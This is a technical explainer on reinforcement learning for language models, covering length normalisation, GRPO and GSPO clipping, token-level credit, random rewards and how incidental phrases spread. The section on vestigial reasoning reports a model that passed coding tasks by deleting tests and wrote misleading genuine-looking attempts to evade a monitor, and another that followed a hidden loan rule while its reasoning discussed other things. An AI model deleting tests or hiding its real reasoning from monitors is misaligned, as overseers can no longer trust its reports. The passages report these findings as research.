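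Length weights would matter less if models were perfectly flexible. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a related method, which trains a model to match a target policy by reducing squared errors in its log-probabilities. Any fixed positive weights leave the target unchanged, because a model that matches it exactly has zero error on every response. A model that cannot match it exactly will have some errors, and the weights influence which ones remain. With weights of $1/T$, the same error counts ten times as much on a 100-token response as on a 1,000-token one.

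### When a biased update still improves the model

An update can point away from the true gradient and still raise the success rate, provided that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Schwab works out when this holds for updates divided by response length. Let $J$ be the success rate, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the mean of 1/length among correct and incorrect responses. With 0–1 rewards and $J$ as the baseline, the average update is

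$$F=\big[(1-J)\,m_++J\,m_-\big]\nabla J+J(1-J)\,(C_+-C_-)$$

The first term is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number. In the second term, $C_+$ is the covariance between 1/length and the response's total score gradient among correct responses, and $C_-$ is the same covariance among incorrect ones.

If all correct responses have one length and all incorrect responses have another, both covariances are zero, and the update points exactly along the true gradient. A difference in average length between the two groups therefore cannot reverse learning by itself. Reversal requires length to vary among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones. The token that lengthens only incorrect responses creates such variation, because some incorrect responses contain it and others don't.

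Schwab gives an example where the update lowers the success rate. A model chooses among three complete outcomes, each with its own logit, and the baseline is the true success rate, 0.9.

| Outcome | Probability | Length | Advantage | Advantage divided by length | Average push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.0090 |
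| Long success | 0.8 | 100 | +0.1 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

The short success has a hundred times the weight of the long one and gains probability at its expense. The logit of failure falls too, but much less than the logit of the long success, which holds most of the probability. After the softmax, failure is therefore slightly more likely than before. This reversal occurs in the example only when the long success is more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also tried 1,176 sets of starting probabilities. None produced a reversal at length ratios of 10 or less, and 13 percent did at a ratio of 100.

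The result depends on how the optimizer changes the probabilities. The natural gradient, an update that corrects for the shape of the softmax, would make failure less likely in this example. Schwab proves that the same holds whenever rewards are 0 or 1 and the model can adjust the probability of every outcome freely. A language model's responses share parameters, so it can't adjust their probabilities freely, and Schwab gives a case where even the natural gradient fails for that reason.

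Training can also recover from a bad start. In a second artificial task, with 27 possible paths, the initial average reward was 0.855. After 512 sampled responses, the update divided by length had lowered it by 0.004, while the undivided update had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 responses, the divided update had reached 0.971 and the undivided one 0.955. The divided update also finished ahead at half and at twice the learning rate. But the best path in this task, a direct answer with a reward of 1, was by far the shortest. A bias towards short successes should help there, so the result may not carry over to problems that need long reasoning.

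### One probability ratio for a whole response

GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in July 2025, replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with their geometric mean, one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Leaving out clipping, the gradient for one group, as Liu, Yin and colleagues derive it, is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}s_i\,A_i\,\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

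GSPO still uses one advantage for the whole response, because there is only one reward, but it also uses one ratio. In GRPO, two tokens in the same response can have different ratios, so clipping can drop one and keep the other. GSPO gives every token the same multiplier, so clipping keeps or drops the whole response, including both an incidental "Okay" and the decisive step. The factor of $1/T_i$ comes from differentiating the geometric mean of the token ratios, so GSPO has sequence averaging built in. On fresh responses, where all the ratios equal 1, the two methods have the same gradient.

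A geometric mean moves very little, so GSPO needs a narrow clip range. Liu, Yin and colleagues allowed ratios between 0.998 and 1.0025. If only one token's probability changes, that token can become 28 percent more likely in a 100-token response, or 12 times as likely in a 1,000-token response, before the ratio reaches the upper limit. Beyond that limit, every token of a response with a positive advantage drops out of the gradient, including those whose probabilities had not changed.

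*ReSPO* (2026) describes a second effect of length, crediting a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues. The exact correction for an outdated response is the ratio of its total probabilities under the new and old models. GSPO raises this ratio to the power $1/T$, which weakens the correction more as responses get longer. A GSPO ratio of 1.002 means that a 100-token response has become 22 percent more likely, but that a 10,000-token response has become nearly 500 million times more likely. The exponent keeps the numbers manageable, but it makes GSPO treat these two changes as equal.

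The lower clipping limit is nearer to 1 than the upper one, so incorrect responses reach theirs after a smaller change, and clipping removes more of them. A short calculation shows how this strengthens the pull towards brevity. Suppose half of all responses are correct, every response has the same length $T$, and clipping removes a fifth of the incorrect ones. With division by length, the average weighted advantage is

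$$0.25\times\frac1T-0.8\times0.25\times\frac1T=\frac{0.05}{T}$$

This is 0.00025 at 200 tokens and 0.0005 at 100, so a token that shortens every response becomes more likely. Without clipping, the two terms would cancel at any length.

Liu, Yin and colleagues removed the division by length from GSPO and named the result Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO). It lengthened responses and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3 percent with GSPO to 41.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's average on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 68.0 to 80.0. On six benchmarks with images, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0 percent with GRPO, 43.6 with GSPO and 45.6 with LUSPO.

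These gains could come from a better gradient or from more room to reason, because LUSPO's text-only models wrote responses 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as GSPO's. With mathematics problems added to the image model's training data, its responses no longer collapsed under GSPO, and LUSPO still led by 2.3 points. This only partly separates the two explanations, because LUSPO's responses were still longer than GSPO's.

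### Comparisons of the rules

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares token averaging with sequence averaging on two versions of Qwen3-8B. With token averaging, the base model learned faster, reached higher peak accuracy and trained more robustly, especially on hard problems. With sequence averaging, the instruction-tuned model learned faster and ended with higher accuracy on most datasets. The paper's explanation is that a tuned model already reasons stably, so weighting all tokens equally is unnecessary or even harmful.

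Variation in length may be a better explanation, because Nohara and colleagues found sequence averaging unstable only on their base model, whose response lengths varied more. But numerical precision may also have contributed. Their other experiments with the Qwen base model used BF16, which is less precise than FP16. When they trained the DeepSeek model in BF16, both runs diverged, and switching to FP16 made training stable.

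In the Countdown experiments by He and colleagues, which started from Qwen2.5 models with no earlier reinforcement learning on the task, sequence averaging beat token averaging at both model sizes. This result does not fit a simple division into base and tuned models. They explain it by saying that overlong responses dominated the gradient, which suggests that the length limit and the task also affect which averaging rule works better.

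A comparison of two averaging rules' accuracy is partly a comparison of response lengths. Nohara and colleagues trained models with token averaging and various length penalties, and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. With token averaging and no length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base's responses averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and it scored 19.5 percent on AIME 2024. A penalty that was stronger on easy problems cut the average to about 6,600 tokens and raised the score to 24.7 percent. On AIME 2025, however, the same model's scores rose with length throughout the range tested, from 13.3 to 21.5 percent. A rule that shortens responses could therefore score higher than another rule on AIME 2024 and lower on AIME 2025, without giving a better or worse gradient.

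The peak arose because, as responses grew longer, the model's most common answer to a question was correct more often, but a larger share of individual responses differed from that answer. Nohara and colleagues measured the average score of single responses, so these deviations lowered the results for long reasoning. A developer who takes a majority vote over many responses might prefer an averaging rule that lets responses grow longer.

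Large runs raise another difficulty, because the rule that learns fastest need not reach the highest score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) rests on more than 400,000 hours of processor time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives the curve that it fits to reward as computation $C$ increases:

$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ controls how quickly the reward approaches that ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the gain. Suppose two rules start from 0.2 with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 processor-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.65 and takes 2,000. The first leads by 0.40 to 0.35 after 1,000 hours, but the second leads by 0.575 to 0.564 after 10,000. A less noisy rule with some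 bias could plausibly behave like the first, and would then look better in a short experiment.

The recommended recipe from that project, ScaleRL, uses prompt-level averaging, which gives every prompt the same total weight, as in *DAPO*'s published formula. It also uses CISPO, a loss from MiniMax that caps large probability ratios without removing the tokens from the gradient. When the researchers replaced parts of the recipe one at a time, the full recipe was slightly better in either final reward or efficiency. Such small differences are hard to interpret because reinforcement learning runs vary, and the researchers used three independent runs of ScaleRL to estimate this variation.

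### What developers have published

Developers have not settled on one rule. The report on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a 2025 vision and language model, found sequence averaging more stable than token averaging, according to He and colleagues. FlashREINFORCE, NVIDIA's 2026 method for training agents, also averages within each response, as Schwab describes. It samples only one response per prompt, so it compares rewards across prompts.

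| Date | System | Published choice |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | Token averaging within each group |
| July 2025 | GSPO | One ratio per response, with division by its length |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Sequence averaging reported as more stable |
| October 2025 | ScaleRL | Prompt-level averaging |
| 2026 | LUSPO | GSPO without the division by length |
| August 2026 | *Falcon Perception-HD* | Case against sequence averaging for long lists of objects |
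| September 2026 | FlashREINFORCE | Sequence averaging, one response per prompt |
| September 2026 | SWE-2 | Length-weighted reward baseline |

Some developers knowingly accept the bias. According to Schwab, an appendix to the FlashREINFORCE report describes its division by length as a practical approximation to an objective without that division. His counterexample shows that such updates are not guaranteed to improve the model, but it does not contradict the gains NVIDIA reports, because the full method also uses probability ratios, filtering and an adaptive optimizer.

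## What experiments show about incidental tokens

### One group, opposite signs

The averaging rule can decide whether a phrase that had no effect on the reward becomes more or less likely. The group used earlier has correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and incorrect ones of 200 and 1,000. In this example, "Let me think" counts as one token, and a single logit sets the model's probability of writing it, which is 0.01 at every position. In a response with an advantage of 1, each occurrence pushes the logit up by 0.99 and every other token pushes it down by 0.01. The response's total push is therefore the number of occurrences minus the expected number.

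The expected numbers are 1, 3, 2 and 10. Suppose the phrase occurs once more than expected in the 100-token response, three times more in the 1,000-token one, and exactly as often as expected in the other two. With advantages of 1 and −1, the pushes are:

| Rule | From the 100-token success | From the 1,000-token failure | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | +0.0025 | −0.00075 | +0.00175 |
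| Token averaging | +0.000625 | −0.001875 | −0.00125 |
| Constant divisor (1,000) | +0.00025 | −0.00075 | −0.0005 |
| Separate averaging | +0.00125 | −0.00125 | 0 |

Every row has the same text and rewards, but the phrase gains under one rule, loses under two, and neither gains nor loses under the fourth.

This is one noisy sample, so it doesn't show the average effect. The number of occurrences has a standard deviation of about 1 in a 100-token response and about 3 in a 1,000-token one, so both surpluses are within normal chance variation. If the phrase affects neither reward nor length, the surplus in each response averages zero over many groups, and so does the net push under all four rules. In groups with these lengths, sequence averaging and token averaging would give the net push opposite signs roughly a quarter of the time. The bias that Fontana and colleagues found on shared openings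 also comes from unequal weights, but it doesn't depend on chance differences in where the phrase occurs, because every response contains the opening.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

If a coin flip decides each reward, every token is incidental. The average push on each token should then be zero, and training should produce only random drift, though the drift can be large. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the average size of a GRPO advantage under random rewards, which comes to 0.93 in a group of eight. The average size under a real reward is 1 when half the responses are correct, so random rewards push tokens almost as hard.

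*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported that training with random rewards made a model better at mathematics. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

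Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. They attribute this to PPO's clipping, which lets the probabilities of likely tokens increase by more than those of rare ones.

When rewards are random, clipping could favour tokens that are already common, as a two-token example shows. Suppose the old model gave a common token a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, and each response's advantage is 1 or −1 with equal chance. If earlier updates on the same batch have raised the rare token to 0.13, above its upper limit of 0.12, clipping removes the updates that would raise it further and keeps those that would lower it, so the average push on it is −0.057. If they have lowered it to 0.07, clipping does the reverse, and the average push is +0.033. The downward push after a rise is stronger than the upward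 push after a fall, so random drift tends to favour the common token.

Chen and colleagues accept that clipping lowers the model's entropy but deny that this explains the gains from random rewards. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal. In their experiments, lower entropy did not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would rule out an explanation that applies only to Qwen's mathematics models.

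Another possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the dispute remains open.

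None of the proposed explanations depends on broadcasting. If every token had its own random advantage, the average update before clipping would still be zero, and clipping would still favour likely tokens. Because the reward was random, it did not favour code-style reasoning, so the experiments show that a habit can spread even when it has no effect on the reward used in training. Code-style reasoning may still have helped the model get the right answer, so it was perhaps not incidental to the mathematics.

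### Correct steps inside wrong answers

A shared advantage also penalises the correct steps in a wrong answer. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested how this affects correct answers. With each of three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, they sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they made one GRPO update to the original model and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct responses.

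Under GRPO, the likelihood of correct responses barely rose for many questions, and it fell for a sizeable share of those given to the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When Deng and colleagues set the negative advantages to zero, the likelihood rose more, often several times as much. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly right. In one example, a response to a question asking for the number of odd primes below 30 listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the whole response, including the correct list of primes.

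The penalty reaches the correct response through the parameters that the two share. In the model's last layer, the overlap between the gradients of two tokens $u$ and $v$ factors into two parts:

$$\big\langle\nabla_W\log\pi(u),\,\nabla_W\log\pi(v)\big\rangle=\big\langle e_u-\pi_u,\;e_v-\pi_v\big\rangle\;\big\langle h_u,\,h_v\big\rangle$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that turns the network's internal state into logits, $h_u$ is that state just before token $u$, $\pi_u$ is the list of token probabilities at that point, and $e_u$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. Penalising a token in a wrong answer does the most damage when a correct answer contains the same token after similar text and the token's probability was well below 1 both times. If only the same two tokens are possible in both contexts, the first factor is 0.32 when the sampled token has probability 0.6 and 0.0002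 when it has probability 0.99.

Deng and colleagues add up these overlaps to score how much each token in a wrong answer harms the correct ones. In the primes example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens raised the likelihood of the correct responses on every question they tested, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

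However, a small rise in likelihood is not necessarily a fault. Text that appears in both a correct and an incorrect response is no reason to prefer either one. With equal token weights and a group-mean baseline, the updates to an opening that every response shares cancel exactly, as they should. In the primes example, the update should concentrate on whether to include 29. Deng and colleagues' results support this view, because training on correct responses alone raised the likelihood of most of them more than GRPO did, but average accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with GRPO.

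Reducing the harmful penalties during full training raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five settings. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, is less reliable than it looks because it was measured with one answer per problem and depended heavily on AMC, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5 percent, or five more correct answers out of 40. The model also solved one more AIME 2024 problem, but its scores fell on two of the other three benchmarks.

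In another of their examples, the cause was the reward. The response reached the right answer, but the checker marked it wrong because it was in the wrong format. Any method of assigning credit would then have to penalise something in a response whose mathematics was sound.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes an even closer match, from a model that answers questions using a search engine. A correct response and an incorrect one differed only in the final answer, "North Queensland Cowboys" versus "North Queensland". If both have the same weight per token and their advantages are 1 and −1, the updates from the text they share cancel, leaving only the update to the choice between "Cowboys" and stopping. Harm requires an imbalance, as in the paper's second case, where the incorrect response was longer and full of text to which the model assigned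 low probability. That text contributed more updates, and larger ones, and the paper attributes a spiral of falling likelihood to responses like this.

If penalties on correct steps did lasting harm, training on nothing but wrong answers should be disastrous. Mu and colleagues tried it with two DeepSeek models. They computed advantages from the full group as usual and then discarded either the correct or the incorrect responses before the update. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and the average over four tests that they class as outside the training domain, though two of those are also mathematics tests:

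| Responses used | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, other tests | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Correct and incorrect | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Incorrect only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Correct only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

Training only on failures worked about as well as ordinary GRPO. When Mu and colleagues added distracting text to the prompt, the models trained this way scored highest.

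The expected-push calculation explains how a model can learn correct steps from wrong answers. Suppose the model takes a correct step half the time and succeeds 90 percent of the time with it and 50 percent without it. Failures that contain the step make up 5 percent of all responses, and each pushes it down. Failures without it make up 25 percent, and each penalises the alternative, which pushes the correct step up by the same amount. In general, if every failure has an advantage of $-b$ and training ignores successes, the average push on option $a$ over option $a'$ is

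$$-b\,p(1-p)\big[(1-Q(a))-(1-Q(a'))\big]=b\,p(1-p)\,[Q(a)-Q(a')]$$

where $p$ is the probability of $a$ and $Q$ is the chance of success after each option. This is the full expected push multiplied by $b$. Failures alone therefore favour the better option on average, and they leave incidental tokens alone. The same is true of successes alone.

Training on a success makes whatever the model happened to write more likely, including incidental tokens, while training on a failure moves probability away from what it wrote. Mu and colleagues therefore suggest that training on successes concentrates probability on a few kinds of answer and that training on failures spreads it out. That could explain why the models trained on failures did better on unfamiliar tests, although their argument rests on a sketch of probability curves.

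### Giving some tokens more of the credit

Li and colleagues test uniform credit directly with outcome-grounded reshaping, which keeps each response's advantage but spreads it unevenly over the tokens. They replace one token at a time with a blank and measure how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Within each response, they rescale these changes to run from 0 to 1. A token at 0.2 then gets half the weight of one at 0.4, and a token at 1 gets three times that weight. Finally, they rescale the weights to average 1, so the sign and total of the response's advantage stay the same.

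Blanking every token in turn is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper estimate that uses gradients. Average scores in percent were:

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| By entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| By effect on the answer, gradient estimate | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| By effect on the answer, blanking | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

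Random weights leave the average direction of the update unchanged. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 raise the noise variance by a third relative to the signal. Random weights lowered the score by half a point at most. A gain of about 2 points therefore suggests that it matters which tokens get the weight, although the table does not show how much scores vary between repeated runs.

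The scores do not measure how much filler the models wrote. Li and colleagues checked their ranking of tokens on 500 correct responses, which provides evidence that it finds decisive tokens. But a model can improve because those tokens get a clearer signal, even if it still opens with "Okay" as often as before. The new weights can also introduce a bias that uniform credit lacks. If two interchangeable phrases get different weights, their updates no longer cancel on average. This can happen when training drops tokens based on their probability.

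He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, came closer to studying filler. For 400 responses to 100 mathematics questions, they recalculated the probability of every token twice, once after adding a comment to the prompt that praised the solution extravagantly and once after adding one that condemned it. More than 80 percent of tokens hardly changed in probability under either comment. Among those that changed under both, over 91 percent changed in the same direction, so the changes did not distinguish good reasoning from bad. The most sensitive tokens were words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and mathematical operators barely changed.

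Their method reduces the credit given to these sensitive tokens and spreads the difference over the rest of the response. They report that it consistently beat GRPO on mathematics with the same number of updates, that moderate reductions worked best, and that stronger ones destabilised training.

This result seems to conflict with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which reported gains from training only on the most uncertain tokens, including many of the same connecting words. Both methods report higher accuracy than uniform training, though one gives "wait" and "thus" less weight and the other trains mostly on such words. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish whether these words are filler. Some surely aren't, since a "wait" that leads the model to check a calculation can change the answer. A token's sensitivity to praise or blame is different from its effect on the outcome.

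Useful text is easier to tell apart from incidental text when a model uses tools. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained a vision model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before it answers. They stopped the response just before the code ran and asked for an answer, then asked again after the model had processed the result. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and the tool call's value was the second score minus the first. The value was 2 if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one, −2 if it did the reverse, and 0 if both answers were right or both were wrong.

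This value determines which parts of the response share the final answer's advantage. When the model already had the right answer before the call, only the reasoning before the call gets credit. When the call turned a correct answer into a wrong one, only the code and the later reasoning get the blame. In a single response, uniform credit rewards a redundant call that happens to accompany a correct answer, as Feng and colleagues say. On average, though, a call that never changes the outcome is neither encouraged nor discouraged, so outcome rewards don't train the model to stop making it.

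*TACO* changes the reward so that training discourages redundant tool calls. It compares each call's value with the others in its group and turns the difference into a second advantage. A redundant call then scores below average whenever the other calls helped on balance. Feng and colleagues report that their agent learned to call tools only when they help, which is closer to a measure of filler than accuracy is. The agent averaged 68.1 percent over 12 benchmarks, against 63.7 percent for the best competing agent of its kind. But the two systems were developed separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uniform credit.

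For preference training, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward model itself to set the weights. They estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the reward model's score, and multiply the estimate by the response's advantage $A$ to get a gain $Ad_t$. The token's share of the credit is then

$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{Ad_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{Ad_k/\tau}}$$

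where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the method spreads the credit. For three tokens with gains of 1, 0 and −1, setting $\tau$ to 1 gives weights of 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. The weights average 1 and are always positive, so every token keeps the direction that GRPO gave it.

Hu and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in every case their method beat GRPO on all four of their measures of response quality. The method should also give filler less weight when filler doesn't affect the reward model's score. But when a phrase raises the score, the method concentrates credit on that phrase, and this more precise credit would spread a verbal habit faster.

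### Reasoning that the answer no longer needs

Trained models sometimes write long reasoning that seems to have little influence on their answers. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares such text to organs that evolution has left without a function. Its main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, for which researchers trained a model to decide on loan applications. They rewarded decisions that followed a hidden rule, such as approving only applicants of a certain nationality, and the model learned to follow the rule while writing about other things.

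Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, then forced the trained model to give its recommendation without any reasoning. Its agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent with the original prompt, and to 81.3 percent with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly unnecessary and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the test can't separate the effect of the format from that of the missing reasoning. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50 percent, and the model would have kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

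The post's explanation of how such text arises holds for a single update but not for the average over many responses. The post argues that training reinforces whatever reasoning accompanies a rewarded answer, whether or not the reasoning helped. On average, though, only text that raises the chance of reward becomes more likely.

The loan experiments fit the average well. The model came to mention the relevant attribute more often when mentioning it correlated with correct decisions at the start of training, and less often when it correlated with wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions an applicant's income will usually treat a high income as a good sign. If the hidden rule is to approve only people with negative net income, mentioning income leads to the wrong decision, so the reward discourages it.

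Text can therefore become common because it helps, and remain after it stops helping. Early in training, writing "the applicant is Canadian" might raise the chance of the right decision. Once the model can apply the rule without writing it down, the sentence makes no difference, so the average push on its probability falls to zero and nothing removes it. Broadcasting adds noise throughout, but even a method that gave each token exactly the credit it deserved would leave the sentence in place. According to the post, a length penalty would probably remove such text, but could teach the model to hide its reasoning in fewer words.

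In the post's other example, the reward directly favoured misleading text. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests, and used a monitor to penalise any mention of this plan. The model began writing long attempts at a genuine solution before deleting the tests.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the idea on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the reasoning off after each token and checked how likely the model was to give the same final answer. Their measure of causal importance is

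$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, $p_T$ is its probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. For tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, they also trained the model to answer directly, and it did about as well or better. This supports the claim that the reasoning text was incidental. It is stronger evidence than the loan test because the model was tested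 in the format it was trained in.

These results don't show that broadcasting is to blame. The score fell on about half the tasks, but a systematic push towards useless reasoning should have lowered it on most of them. Yu and colleagues also raised causal importance, while matching the accuracy of ordinary training, by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and makes sense on its own. They did this without changing the response-level training method.

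Text that looks useless may still help a model reach the right answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that several, including DeepSeek's R1, mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53 percent, but the cut may also have removed useful calculations. In a post about the study, its author adds that among many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with success. The model may therefore need the steps in those passages but not the strange wording.

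### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare first-hand account of how training led a model to use a particular word more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

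OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with creature words. These words were therefore probably not incidental, and exact credit for each token would also have reinforced them.

The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because playful responses may both mention goblins and score well for other reasons. Given the text before it, the word might have added nothing. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same response and scoring it again would test this, but the account does not describe such a test. If the score stayed the same, the word would have been incidental, and something else would have to explain why it became more common, such as parameters it shares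 with playful language that did raise the reward.

The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. This kind of transfer is unsurprising because the same parameters produce both sets of responses. OpenAI also found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

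Fine-tuning a model to imitate an earlier model's responses can spread incidental words, because it moves the new model towards the earlier model's word frequencies. A word that had become common by chance would be passed on in the same way as one that the reward had favoured. Reinforcement learning on a model's own new responses does not spread incidental words in this way, because the updates to an incidental word's probability cancel on average.

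OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the creature words.
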